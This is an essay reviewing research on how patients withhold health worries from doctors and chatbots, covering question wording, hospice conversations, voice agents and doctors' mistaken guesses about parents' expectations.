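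People also leave things out when they have no reason to hide them. In a University of Oxford trial described in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, almost 1,300 volunteers consulted older models such as GPT-4o about invented cases. The volunteers identified the right condition less than 35% of the time. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone identified it 94.5% of the time from the written cases. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, the Oxford researchers explain that some volunteers gave incomplete information. In other conversations, the chatbot misread a key detail or the volunteer overlooked the right answer. The volunteers were describing somebody else's illness, so shame can't explain what they omitted. They probably didn't know which details mattered.

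Asking questions can bring out some of what people hold back. Breda and colleagues, who work at Google, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five versions of a symptom chatbot. One version let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before settling on a diagnosis, and were about 28% more accurate on average. But the researchers measured diagnoses, and a chatbot can reach the right diagnosis without finding out what the user is afraid of.

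### Embarrassing facts

The best-known evidence that people open up to machines comes from a 2014 experiment at the University of Southern California, described in CXM's trade article *Customers Confess to AI What They Would Never Tell Your Team*. The researchers had people talk to a virtual interviewer, telling some that a human controlled it and others that it ran by itself. Those who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of judgement, and observers rated them as more honest about their symptoms. The article also cites a 2024 review which found that people tend to disclose more to conversational software than to humans or online forms.

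Several newer studies of health care suggest the opposite. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine themselves in a mental health consultation that ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" The wording was the same for everyone, but the questioner was a doctor in the room, a doctor typing, or a chatbot. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 for the doctor in the room, 4.23 for the typing doctor and 3.85 for the chatbot. Participants also felt no less inhibited with the chatbot.

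This is weaker evidence against chatbots than it looks, because the gap between the chatbot and the typing doctor was small enough to be chance (p = 0.15). So much of the overall difference could come from typing, whoever is on the other end. People in the typing doctor's group also tended to agree that they had chatted with a machine, averaging 5.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.92 in the chatbot group.

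*Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend* reports a similar ranking from a larger experiment. Disclosure scores were highest for a human doctor, lower for a doctor working with an AI system and lowest for an AI system alone. They were generally lower in psychiatry than in the other three medical fields, although scores for a human doctor didn't differ significantly between psychiatry and dermatology. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes a study in which participants revealed more about themselves to a chatbot if they thought it was a person.

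The Würzburg and California results are compatible because they concern different things. Reis and colleagues measured how fully people described ordinary symptoms, such as those of flu, which few people are ashamed of. The California team measured honesty about matters that people hide for fear of being judged. An interviewer also asked the California participants questions, while the Würzburg participants had to decide for themselves what to write. Someone could easily describe symptoms less fully to a machine and still admit to it that they drink a bottle of wine most evenings. The woman may not be ashamed of her fear about the aunt, only unsure that it belongs in a question about a headache. If so, a machine that makes her feel less judged does little to bring it out.

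The newer experiments conflict with the California one, probably in part because they asked people to predict how they would behave in an imagined scene. *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) found that the mechanisms behind what people actually share differ from those behind what they intend to share. Privacy concerns reduced actual disclosure, but less so when the matter was highly sensitive. The imagined scenes can't be the whole explanation, because the participants in the study Dolan describes really were talking to a chatbot. Those participants also found the supposed human more emotionally supportive, so perhaps people disclose to a machine to avoid judgement but to a person to get sympathy.

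Hypothetical questions can also miss the people who matter most here, those who go to a chatbot because they can't face a doctor. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine using a chatbot about conditions ranging from anaemia to an eating disorder. Willingness to share personal information averaged 2.61 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between sensitive and other conditions. But in the scenarios, the person saw a doctor or psychologist before using the chatbot, so the survey didn't cover people who avoid that first visit.

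Someone who is uncomfortable telling a professional about a worry may tell nobody if they don't tell a chatbot. *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* reports that only 47.4% of 500 patients would be comfortable sharing mental health information with a chatbot, but about a quarter weren't comfortable sharing it with a mental health professional. It would be useful to know how many of that quarter would tell a chatbot instead. Pew found that 18% of American adults use chatbots for health information they are uncomfortable talking about, which suggests that the number isn't negligible.

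People often want to withhold their identity more than their symptoms. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a survey about sexual health chatbots, participants were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than identifying details. *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment* draws on interviews with patients with social anxiety, who valued an AI assistant partly because nobody else could see them using it. One hadn't told friends about it. By using a chatbot, these people avoid a listener's reaction, but the chatbot also keeps a record, so anyone who worries about who might read it has a reason to be vague.

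### When the software sounds more like a person

Patients' answers may also depend on how the software talks. Dora, a voice assistant from the British company Ufonia, telephones patients on behalf of hospitals. *Empathy as interactional accomplishment in clinical interactions with a conversational agent* (Hazel, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) uses conversation analysis to study its follow-up calls after cataract surgery. When an earlier version asked "how are you feeling today", patients typically waited more than a second before saying "good" or "i'm okay" in a flat or falling tone. Hazel and colleagues take this to mean that patients were treating Dora as a device for logging information.

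Later versions got fuller answers. One patient said "okay. apart from dry eyes?" and another "not too bad at all. thank you?" A third reported being absolutely fine and asked how Dora was. Most of these answers ended on a rising tone, which in conversation between people can invite the other speaker to go on. The mention of dry eyes is the most useful to a hospital. The patient added it after the expected answer, so software that recorded only "okay" would have missed the one thing worth following up.

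The study can't establish what changed the patients' behaviour. Hazel and colleagues selected extracts to illustrate a pattern and didn't count how often it occurred. Ufonia changed the voice, the response time, the language model and its instructions at once between versions, and the researchers make no claim about which change mattered. Four of the six authors work for Ufonia, and some of the callers were testers, not patients.

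The wording of Dora's question may also explain the difference. In eight of the ten extracts from the earlier version, Dora asked how the patient was "feeling". In all three later extracts that include the question, it asked how the patient was "doing", which sounds more like a greeting and invites a thank-you. When the earlier version asked a man by name how he was doing, he also replied "i'm okay thank you". Patients in those later extracts paused for between 1.2 and 1.7 seconds before answering, about as long as with the earlier version. Apart from the dry eyes, most of what they added was courtesy.

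Other evidence suggests that a listener's behaviour matters, whatever people believe about who is listening. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes earlier research in which dermatologists secretly wrote a chatbot's replies. People sent these disguised doctors more messages than they sent to language models, and answered questions more often. Only the supposed reader changed in Würzburg, whereas here people thought they were talking to a chatbot in both cases, and the difference was in how well it conversed.

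Designers often hope that a chatbot's kind words will lead people to say more. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Health Inquiry with AI*, tested this on 48 people in mainland China. Each participant read a scenario, played its character and chatted with a chatbot about a general health problem, an embarrassing one or a mental health one. The chatbot expressed empathy in words, in images, in both or not at all. Empathic words, with or without images, lengthened each of the participants' replies by five or six Chinese characters, perhaps three words. Images alone had no significant effect.

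The researchers then coded the replies for questions, expressions of concern, firm opinions and background that the chatbot hadn't asked for. Empathy made no significant difference to any of them, but participants expressed far more concern, and volunteered more background, when the scenario was about mental health. Zheng and colleagues suspect the extra words were largely politeness, much like the thank-yous to Dora.

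With 48 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A bigger problem is that the participants were playing a role. Several expressed alarm when they read that their character had small bumps on the skin, but they had no fear of their own that a kind remark might lead them to reveal. The result is a good reason not to treat longer replies as a sign that a chatbot is getting people to reveal more, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a frightened person would respond to sympathy.

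Nearly all the interviewees in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reported telling a chatbot more when it seemed empathic. One had talked to it a lot about grieving for their father. But these are recollections, and the cause could run the other way, since a person who describes their grief at length gives a chatbot more to respond to sympathetically. Sympathy also made one interviewee feel manipulated, when a chatbot acknowledged their frustration without dealing with the problem. They said it "comes across as skipping over the issue." A few interviewees stuck to typing because they thought speaking made it too easy to let personal information slip, so getting people to say more doesn't always help them.

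### What real chats contain

Logs of real conversations avoid the problem of invented illnesses. For *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) assembled HealthChat-11K, about 11,000 English-language health conversations from two public collections of chats with language models. The conversations are short, and in 55% of them the user sent one message, got one reply and stopped. The average message was 24 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), or fewer than 20 words.

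Open emotion was rare. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which labelled the messages, detected a negative reaction in 1.99% of conversations and a positive one in 1.23%. By contrast, 92% of the Dutch GP visits that Butalid and colleagues coded contained a hinted or stated concern.

Most of that gap probably comes from the researchers counting different things. The Dutch coders listened for hints in visits that the GPs had already classed as psychosocial. Paruchuri and colleagues labelled how users reacted during a chat, and their negative category includes disagreeing with the chatbot, which needn't involve distress. They would most likely label a message like the one about the aunt as background plus a request for information. They also point out that people may hold back if they know their chats will go into a public dataset. The 2% is therefore a poor guide to how many users were frightened, but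 it does suggest that a chatbot that responds to distress only when users say they are upset will seldom do so. When users did react positively or negatively, the conversation typically ended after the chatbot's next reply, and only disagreement tended to continue.

Paruchuri and colleagues give examples of users leaving out context, but no overall rate. One user asked how to lower a laboratory value and mentioned only later that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done. That fact changes both the answer and the question, because someone who asks after hearing it may be hoping the clinician was wrong. Logs reveal an omission like this only if the user later adds the missing information, and more than half of these users never sent a second message. Any count based on the logs alone would therefore be too low.

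Single messages are even more common in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), which analyses patients' conversations with a chatbot from 956 visits. Of these conversations, 81.5% consisted of one message and one reply. The researchers sorted messages into questions about symptoms, test results, treatments, tests, lifestyle, where and when to seek care, and administration. One patient asked about getting tested at the CDC: "do I have to use my real name?" The researchers correctly list this as an administrative inquiry, but it also strongly suggests that the patient is afraid of somebody finding out.

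Questions that don't seem to be about anyone in particular can also come from a personal worry. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot and found that general health information was the largest category, at 40.7%. But according to Digital Watch's *Health queries dominate AI chatbot use, study finds*, users often phrased these questions in ways that reflected personal concerns. Axios' *Phones fuel more personal AI prompts* (2026) reports that people on phones were far more likely than people at computers to ask about specific symptoms in themselves or a relative, and that their questions were more urgent and emotionally sensitive. This difference between large groups is too faint a clue to infer that any one person is worried because they typed on a phone.

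Private chat histories contain a good deal more personal material than the public collections might suggest. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compared people's chats with their scores on the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Among people who scored 10 or more, 34.6% of conversations about physical or mental health involved a high level of disclosure, compared with 26.1% among people who scored lower. Even the higher scorers kept roughly two thirds of these conversations fairly impersonal. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks through diaries and interviews, and found that they used language models for information and decisions but also for emotional support, which would be hard to detect from a single exchange about a test result.

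A fact that someone leaves out of today's message may appear in one from last month. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 health conversations. Emotional wellbeing was the main subject of 17.2% of the health conversations in Brazil but only 1.8% in Nigeria, so one country's figure is a poor guide to another's.

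The researchers had a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rate the safety of ChatGPT's replies twice, first using only the conversation and then adding a profile of health conditions, habits and circumstances that the user had revealed in earlier conversations. About one in four conversations rated safe without the profile were rated unsafe with it. Advice on fasting, for example, is harmless to most healthy adults but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Ratings changed most for fitness conversations, which went from among the safest to among the riskiest, followed by conversations about emotional wellbeing.

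The exact share is uncertain, because the judge was a language model, not a doctor, and may overestimate danger when given a list of someone's illnesses. The profiles also included lasting, health-related details from all of a user's earlier conversations, whether or not ChatGPT could draw on those conversations at the time. But the users in these cases had already told the chatbot these details, sometimes months before, so they weren't really holding anything back. They presumably saw no reason to repeat them or didn't realise they mattered.

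The woman with the headache could be in the same position. Suppose that a few months earlier she had asked the same chatbot to help her choose a reading for her aunt's funeral, and had mentioned the brain tumour while describing her aunt. If the chatbot can use past conversations, it can link the headache to her aunt even when her new message says only "headache on and off for 3 weeks, is that normal?" She may have forgotten mentioning the tumour, and might be taken aback to see it in an answer about paracetamol.

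## Asking questions that let a worry come out

If the woman with the headache doesn't hint at her fear, and the chatbot has no earlier conversation to draw on, it can learn of the fear only by asking. Textbooks on medical interviewing recommend that doctors ask patients, "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) compared that question with a version that replaced "anything" with "something".

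### "Something else" or "anything else"

Twenty family doctors from Los Angeles County and a Pennsylvania town took part in a study with 224 patients who had come about an acute complaint. Before the visit, the patients listed what they wanted to discuss. Each doctor saw four patients in the usual way and then watched an educational video. In later visits, once the patient had described the main complaint, some of the doctors asked whether there was "anything else" the patient wanted to address, while the others asked whether there was "something else". The researchers filmed the visits and counted the listed concerns that never came up.

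*Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary from the US agency that funded the study, reports that 90% of patients who had just written down more than one concern said yes when the doctor asked about "something else", but only 53% did when the doctor asked about "anything else". Asking about "something else" reduced unmet concerns by 78% compared with the usual visits, and neither question made visits longer. In the usual visits, 37% of patients with several concerns left with a non-trivial one unmet, and doctors had asked fewer than 5% of these patients whether there was more.

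The explanation is partly grammatical. English speakers say "I don't have any pain" but not "I have any pain", because "any" belongs mostly in negative sentences and "some" mostly in positive ones. A question with "any" in it therefore nudges patients slightly towards answering "no", presumably without most of them noticing. "No" is also the answer that doesn't hold anyone up.

Heritage and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between visits where doctors asked about "anything else" and usual visits (p = 0.12). But only patients with several concerns could show an effect, and the study had few of them, so the question may still help a little. The gap between 90% and 53% is stronger evidence because it compares the two questions directly.

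Wording also seems to matter when the subject is much harder to talk about. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* examines how emergency department staff ask about self-harm. More than half of their questions invited a no, as "You're not having thoughts like that now?" would. Patients disclosed self-harm in 8% of cases after a question that invited a no, and in 65% after one that invited a yes. The questions were not randomly assigned, and staff may have asked the yes-inviting ones mainly when they already believed a patient was at risk, so the whole difference can't be attributed to wording. But when patients answered no to a no-inviting question, 35% showed signs of disengagement or sounded unconvinced.

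### A British trial with few unmet concerns

Leydon, Stuart and colleagues (2018), in *Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns*, ran a similar experiment with 21 GPs and 320 patients in the south of England. One group of GPs asked "Are there any other concerns that you'd like to discuss today?", another asked the same question with "some" in place of "any", and a control group consulted as usual. The choice of word made no visible difference, but there was little room for one, because only nine of the 252 patients with complete answers, three of them in the control group, left without raising everything they had planned to.

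One reason is that patients often raised further concerns without being asked, as they did in 51% of the 144 consultations where the GPs had no special instructions. The GPs asked about a specific issue in 38%, often because of something in the notes, but asked an early general question in only 8%. Concerns were also easier to raise in this sample, because more than four in five patients reported high health literacy, the GPs had an interest in communication, and patients with delicate problems may have refused to be filmed. "Are there some other concerns" is also arguably odd English, and may not raise the same expectation as "something else".

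In Leydon and colleagues' trial, patients whose GPs seldom asked early raised their planned concerns just as reliably as those whose GPs usually did. Their suggestion that asking early may matter more than the exact words is plausible, but the trial doesn't show it.

Nine out of 252 seems hard to reconcile with Barry and colleagues' finding that only four of 35 patients said everything they had come with. Most of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. Patients in the British trial wrote down an average of 1.67 concerns on a questionnaire. Barry and colleagues' interviewers also drew out feared illnesses and unwanted treatments, so their lists were much longer. A woman who writes "headache" on a questionnaire and then talks about her headache counts as having raised all her planned concerns, even if she is also thinking about her aunt and doesn't say so.

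### Planned topics and hidden fears

In *How Patients Understand Physicians' Solicitations of Additional Concerns*, Robinson and Heritage (2016) analysed 144 filmed American visits to see what patients take these questions to mean. The visits were apparently the ones in which the doctors from the 2007 experiment had asked their assigned question. Patients took the questions as asking for new problems, ones that had come up since the last visit and needed a diagnosis. They were less likely to mention a condition the doctor already knew about, even if it was bothering them.

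Asking whether a patient has something else she wants to address suits a fear even less well than it suits an old illness. The woman with the headache has one problem, and her fear is about that problem, so she can truthfully say no.

Neither question in the 2007 experiment changed how often patients raised concerns that were missing from their lists, which supports the same conclusion. If "something else" had drawn out fears that people would not put on a form, patients should have raised such concerns more often. The research on "some" and "any" is thus good evidence about topics that patients had planned to raise, but much weaker evidence about hidden fears. There is little research on the fears themselves. Barnes and Woods found that few of the studies they reviewed had looked systematically at how patients express worries about illness.

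Doctors who ask late also tend to ask badly. Barnes and Woods describe American recordings in which doctors said "Any other concerns?" while typing, without looking at the patient, or while getting up. Chatbots often end answers about health with a close equivalent, "Let me know if you have any other questions". This line contains the wrong word, comes when the matter looks finished, and doesn't need a reply.

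### Writing it down beforehand

A patient who finds it hard to interrupt a doctor might be able to write a worry down in the waiting room. Middleton, McKinley and Gillies (2006), in *Effect of patient completed agenda forms and doctors' education about the agenda*, tested this with 46 English GPs and 976 appointments. In half of the appointments, patients wrote on a form why they had come and what they expected, and gave it to the doctor. About two thirds of the GPs also attended a one-day workshop on finding out what patients want.

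The GPs identified an average of 1.7 problems in an ordinary consultation. The form added 0.2, the workshop added 0.3, and together they added 0.5. Consultations ran 0.9 minutes longer with the form and 1.9 minutes longer with both. Each problem took about five minutes in every group. The GPs counted the problems and timed the consultations themselves, and they knew which patients had brought a form, so the small gains may be slightly overstated.

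Even after filling in a form, patients were just as likely as before to say "by the way" and raise something once the doctor thought the consultation was over. Perhaps people save for the end what they wouldn't write on a form ten minutes earlier. Early, Everden and colleagues (2018) found a worse result in *Patient agenda setting in respiratory outpatients*. Their form had no significant effect on whether patients felt the doctor had discussed what mattered to them, and it may have made the visit worse for some.

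Specific written questions may bring out worries better than a blank space. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* describes a form for GP patients that asked directly about their problems. Patients said this made it easier to raise low mood and other things they found hard to talk about. One woman with lupus had a pain in her side and feared it came from her liver. She had kept this worry to herself because she didn't want to seem to be telling a doctor what they should know. The evidence is what patients told the researchers, and there is no count of how many fears the form brought out.

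The word "worried" can put people off. *Engaging older adults in diagnostic safety* reports on a focus group that reviewed a note sheet for clinic visits. The group replaced "what are you worried about" with "is there anything else going on?" because patients might not feel comfortable admitting in writing that they were worried. The new question is less direct and, judging by the 2007 experiment, makes patients more likely to answer no. "What's been on your mind about this?" would avoid both the word "worried" and the push towards a no, though nobody seems to have tested it.

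### How hospice doctors approach the subject of dying

Nearly everyone avoids mentioning their fear of death. Hospice doctors are supposed to give dying patients the chance to talk about it without forcing the subject on anyone who isn't ready. *Engaging Terminally Ill Patients in End of Life Talk* (Pino, Parry and colleagues, 2016) used conversation analysis to study how doctors manage this. The team filmed or taped consultations at one English hospice and had everyone's consent to analyse 37 of them. In 14 of these, involving three experienced doctors, the talk turned to the patient's own decline and death.

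The doctors most often opened up talk about death by asking a patient or companion to say more about something one of them had already said (48 times, from one to six times per consultation). They also asked general exploratory questions (33 times), hinted at death or raised it themselves (16 times), and proposed discussing it (9 times).

The 48 requests came in three forms, which the doctors tended to use in a particular order, starting with an open question about the patient's thoughts. One man with cancer had come with his brother, who explained that the man became breathless and panicked when the pain was bad. The doctor asked the man, "what's going through your mind at that time?" The man said it was just a cough. The doctor asked what he thought was going to happen, and then what he was thinking. The man said that when he got the pain he thought, "this is it now".

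Pino and colleagues call this a fishing question. It asks for the patient's thoughts without suggesting what they might be. This makes it narrower than "tell me more", which would probably have produced more about the cough. Nobody had asked the man to discuss death, so he didn't have to refuse, and he could have answered just as well by talking more about his cough.

Later in the consultation, the doctor would return to the patient's own words, often with an opening such as "you said" or "you mentioned". A woman with severe heart failure had spoken of fear and of "the reality of knowing what's happening". After the conversation moved on, the doctor came back to this and suggested that "part of it is the fear of what might happen". She answered that she had never been frightened of dying "until just lately". The doctor had changed her meaning slightly by adding "what might happen", which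 shifted the focus to the future, but he left it to her to say what she was afraid of.

Returning to a patient's words in this way also lets the patient correct the listener. Another patient had said he felt like throwing in the towel, which sounds as if he wanted to give up living. When the doctor mentioned it, he explained that he meant he would stop taking the pills. She checked that she had understood, he said yes, and she accepted his answer. If she had assumed he was in despair and sympathised, she would have been responding to something he hadn't said.

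The doctors put a specific guess to the patient only after open questions had repeatedly failed to bring out a worry. The man who had talked about the towel had motor neurone disease, and he said the death of another hospice patient had "brought everything back home". Even when making a guess, the doctor avoided the word "dying" and asked whether the death had made him think about himself. He said he had thought, "well you're going to die one day".

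A guess about what worries a patient is harder to avoid than an open question, because the patient has to agree or disagree. *Physiotherapists' Approaches to Patients' Concerns in Back Pain Consultations* describes a woman with a bad back who had talked about "the damage" from an earlier injury and said she didn't want it to happen again. The physiotherapist asked whether she felt her back was still damaged and whether that worried her. "Yeah I guess so," she said. The guess was fair because it used her own word, but her answer could have been relief at being understood or just politeness. Deciding when to move from an open question to a guess is a separate and important judgement.

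One man with a tumour of the digestive tract was complaining of back pain. When the doctor asked whether he had had any thoughts about it, he complained about his GP. She asked what was worrying him most, and he said the back pain. Finally she asked what he thought was happening with the tumour, and he said that he tried to shut his mind off it and didn't want to talk about it. She accepted this and soon began to end the consultation, but she had already pushed him into an outright refusal, which the open questions are supposed to spare people.

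Pino and colleagues don't show how often these questions work. They studied the 14 consultations in which death came up and looked for what had prompted the subject, so their examples lean towards success. The consultations averaged 48 minutes, the doctors had years of practice, and patients in a hospice may half expect to discuss death. The researchers also had no interviews showing whether patients were glad the doctor had asked.

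### The trouble with the word "cue"

Guidance for doctors often advises them to bring up dying by "responding to cues". Pino and colleagues object to the term because it implies that the patient was hinting on purpose and that the doctor took the remark as a hint. The recordings don't establish either. The woman with heart failure might have meant the fear of not being able to breathe. She later talked about dying, but that doesn't prove she had it in mind when she mentioned fear. The doctor may just have seen a good place to raise the subject. Pino and colleagues propose calling such a remark a "possible" end-of-life consideration, which leaves open what the patient intended.

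The objection is partly about the word "hint". Under the Verona definition, a remark counts as a hint if it suggests an unpleasant feeling, whether or not the patient meant anything by it. The definition still implies that the feeling exists, which a coder working from a recording usually can't check. Some of the hints that the Italian neurologists closed down may have had little or no feeling behind them, but they would still have been good places to ask a question.

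When a patient says "My aunt was only 46", a chatbot can ask what happened to the aunt without first working out whether the remark conceals a fear. But it has to be careful about what it concludes. If a chatbot with a memory stored "user is afraid of a brain tumour" because of that remark, it would have recorded a possibility as a fact, and the mistake could affect every later conversation about her health.

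Pino and colleagues add that the word "responding" suggests the doctor has to act at once. In their recordings, doctors often let a remark go and returned to it later. A chatbot can do the same, with the advantage that it can quote the person's exact words.

### A worked exchange

Suppose the woman types only, "Headache on and off for 3 weeks. Is that normal?" and doesn't mention her aunt. The chatbot should first tell her briefly that headaches like this are common and ask whether she has had any weakness, vomiting or change in her sight, since any of these would change the rest of the conversation. It would be a mistake to start by asking about her thoughts. Many users leave after a single reply, so a message containing only questions might give her no help.

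She replies that she has had none of those. The chatbot could say that this makes a serious cause less likely and then ask, "When the headache comes on, what goes through your mind?" Many chatbots would instead explain tension headaches and recommend paracetamol, much as her GP did. Asking "Are you worried about anything?" would make a no more likely, because she would have to admit to being worried to say yes. If the chatbot told her that it understands how frightening this must be, it would be assuming a fear that nothing she has typed suggests.

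She might answer, "Mostly how annoying it is. I never used to get them." The second sentence may or may not hint at a worry. The chatbot can keep the subject open by repeating her words and asking about them: "You said you never used to get them. What do you make of the change?" Rewording her answer as "So you're concerned about the change" would attribute to her a concern she hasn't expressed. Barnes and Woods note that summarising can also keep patients from saying more, even though doctors are widely advised to do it.

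If she then writes, "Probably nothing. It's how it started with my aunt, though," the chatbot needs only to ask what happened to her aunt. The woman says it was a brain tumour. The chatbot now knows, without guessing, what worry its answer has to address. But finding this out took four messages from the chatbot, which is a lot to ask of someone who wanted to know if a headache was normal.

In another version, when asked what goes through her mind, she says, "Nothing really. Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" The chatbot should answer that and stop probing for a worry. The hospice doctors had good reason to keep trying, because they knew their patients were dying. A chatbot talking to someone with an ordinary headache has no such reason, and asking a third or fourth time would start to suggest that there was something to be afraid of.

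### Too many questions, or the same question every time

If a chatbot tried to save time by asking a patient in one message where her pain is, how long it lasts, and about her medicines, sleep, sight and worries, she would probably answer the easy questions and skip the one about worries. The chatbot couldn't tell whether she had overlooked it or declined to answer. After a list of questions about symptoms, it would also look like a request for one more symptom. Robinson and Heritage found that patients hear questions about further concerns this way.

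None of the trials described here compared stacked questions with single ones, so this is reasoning from spoken conversation. Spreading questions over several messages also has a drawback, because a person who leaves after the first reply will miss the later ones. It seems sensible to group the checks for danger, which are quick to answer and all needed, and to ask about her thoughts in a separate message. The hospice doctor did ask the man with the cough two questions almost at once, but they were two attempts at the same question.

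Asking in every conversation has different drawbacks. Summers, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Soliciting additional concerns in the primary care consultation*, interviewed 18 of the GPs from the British trial. Most saw the value of asking about further concerns but disagreed about doing it routinely. One thought it might encourage people to bring up things that make little difference to their health. Another said that if a patient bursts into tears, asking about other complaints means "you're belittling their first one". Some asked only when a patient seemed nervous, had come about something trivial or lingered after the problem had been dealt with.

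The GPs' biggest worry was time. They have about ten minutes per patient while others wait, and several were afraid of raising problems they couldn't deal with in that time. A chatbot has no queue, so this objection mostly doesn't apply, but the user's patience is still limited. Someone who wants to know the maximum dose of an antihistamine will find it strange if the chatbot asks what is going through their mind. After the third time, they will ignore the question or type whatever makes it go away, as many of the cataract patients did when Dora asked how they were feeling.

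A chatbot that waits for a hint, however, would miss the woman with the headache. A reasonable compromise would be to ask one open question when a symptom is unexplained or keeps coming back, and none when somebody wants a simple fact, but that is only a guess. To test it, researchers would need to know how many people had a fear to begin with, and how many others found the question intrusive.

### A voice agent that asks about dying

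In *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations*, Rahman, Cheriyan and colleagues (2026) built a voice agent, ED GOAL-AI, for a task close to that of the hospice doctors. Fifty-five older patients, with an average age of 74, talked to it in the emergency department of a large North American hospital system. The agent had about five minutes to ask five questions. It started with "What does a good day look like for you?" and then asked about the patient's understanding of their illness, what mattered most in future care, and whether they had discussed this with the people close to them. The last question was what would be most important "if time becomes short". When an answer was brief or unclear, the agent could ask up to two follow-up questions.

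Forty-nine of the 55 patients finished the conversation, which took four and a half minutes on average, and 52 rated the agent as completely respectful. Patients rated how well they felt heard and understood at 4.25 out of 5 for the agent and 4.49 for their doctors. The difference could be due to chance, but the study is too small to show that the two are equal. The ratings also aren't directly comparable, because patients hadn't had the same conversation with their doctors.

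The questions start with subjects far from death and move closer to it, rather as the hospice doctors' did. But the list was fixed, so every patient who got to the end heard the question about time becoming short, although 35 of the 55 had qualified for the study by age and not because of a serious illness. A hospice doctor would have built on what the patient had said about a good day, and might never have raised the subject. Rahman and colleagues measured whether patients completed the conversation and found it acceptable, but not whether anyone voiced a fear they had kept from the staff.

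Some of the failures were technical. The agent got stuck repeating a question in two conversations, and in another it made statements about a diagnosis, which its instructions prohibited. The researchers traced these faults to how the software stored the conversation, and saw no more technical failures after they fixed it. The agent ran on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model far less capable than the chatbots most people use now.

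Other failures were harder to explain as bugs. Several seriously ill patients became tearful, and the agent told them things like "I completely understand". Clinicians learn to say something like "I can only imagine" instead, because "I completely understand" claims an experience they haven't had. That claim is even stranger from a machine. Research staff were beside the patients throughout, and a doctor trained in these conversations was available if a patient became distressed. Someone who tells a chatbot at home that they are afraid of dying may be alone when it replies.

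## Deciding whether to name a worry the patient has not stated

An open question doesn't always bring out a fear. The woman with the headache could answer "Nothing really" and go on thinking about her aunt. A chatbot that suspects this can drop the subject, or it can name the worry by offering a specific guess: "Are you afraid this could be a brain tumour?"

### What a guess can gain and lose

One reason to name a worry is that some patients will never raise it themselves. Victoria Morton, one of the patients Barry and colleagues interviewed, feared that her daughter's cough would do lasting damage, and left without saying so. Saying "yes" to a guess takes much less courage than bringing up a tumour unprompted. Naming the fear would also show the woman with the headache that her listener doesn't find it ridiculous, and her doctor could tell her why he had looked into her eyes.

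A listener who waits to be sure of a worry before naming it will usually say nothing. According to *Medically unexplained symptoms in primary care*, patients whose symptoms have no physical explanation give doctors a cue in nearly every consultation about them, such as mentioning stress or referring tentatively to a serious disease. Doctors generally don't follow up on these cues.

A wrong guess can give the patient a new fear. If a chatbot mentions a brain tumour to someone who had blamed her headache on her new glasses, she might reasonably conclude that a tumour is a real possibility, since she consulted the chatbot for its medical knowledge. Answering "no" won't make her forget it. A wrong guess can also offend, because a person in pain may take a question about her worries to mean that the pain is imagined. And if the listener believes the guess, it can change the treatment.

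A chatbot can do harm by naming a patient's worry even when it guesses correctly. The patient may know what she is afraid of and not want to talk about it at that moment, like the hospice patient who tried not to think about his tumour. Naming the fear takes that choice away from her, or at least forces her to refuse to discuss it.

Patients' replies probably make a chatbot's guesses about unstated worries look better than they are. A patient who feels relieved often says so, but one who feels offended or newly frightened may just stop typing.

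### Antibiotics that parents had not asked for

The best clinical evidence on doctors' wrong guesses is about what people want from a visit rather than what they fear. In the late 1990s, the paediatrician Rita Mangione-Smith and her colleagues surveyed 306 American parents who had brought in a child with a cough, congestion, earache or sore throat. Before the visit, the parents reported what they expected. Afterwards, the ten doctors reported what they thought the parents had expected.

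Antibiotics don't work against viruses. But when pediatricians in one study thought an illness was viral, they still prescribed antibiotics 62% of the time if they believed the parent wanted them, and 7% of the time if they didn't (*The relationship between perceived parental expectations and pediatrician antimicrobial prescribing behavior*, 1999). Parents' actual expectations were not associated with prescribing. Doctors who thought a parent wanted antibiotics were also more likely to diagnose a bacterial infection (70% against 31%), so that belief may have affected the diagnosis too. Parents who expected antibiotics and didn't get them were no less satisfied, but parents were less satisfied when the doctor didn't communicate with them as they had expected.

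*Why do physicians think parents expect antibiotics?* (2003) used audio recordings of these visits to find out where the doctors got the idea. Parents who suggested a diagnosis raised the odds that the doctor would think they expected antibiotics about fivefold, and those who resisted a viral diagnosis raised the odds nearly threefold. The paper suggests that such parents may have wanted to hear that the child wasn't seriously ill, or that they had been right to come. If so, the doctors mistook hints at a worry for requests for antibiotics.

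A larger study followed, using film of 522 visits to 38 paediatricians in Los Angeles. In *Ruling Out the Need for Antibiotics*, Mangione-Smith, Elliott and colleagues (2006) estimated that doctors wrongly prescribed antibiotics for 33.7% of viral illnesses when they thought the parent expected them, and for 2.0% when they didn't.

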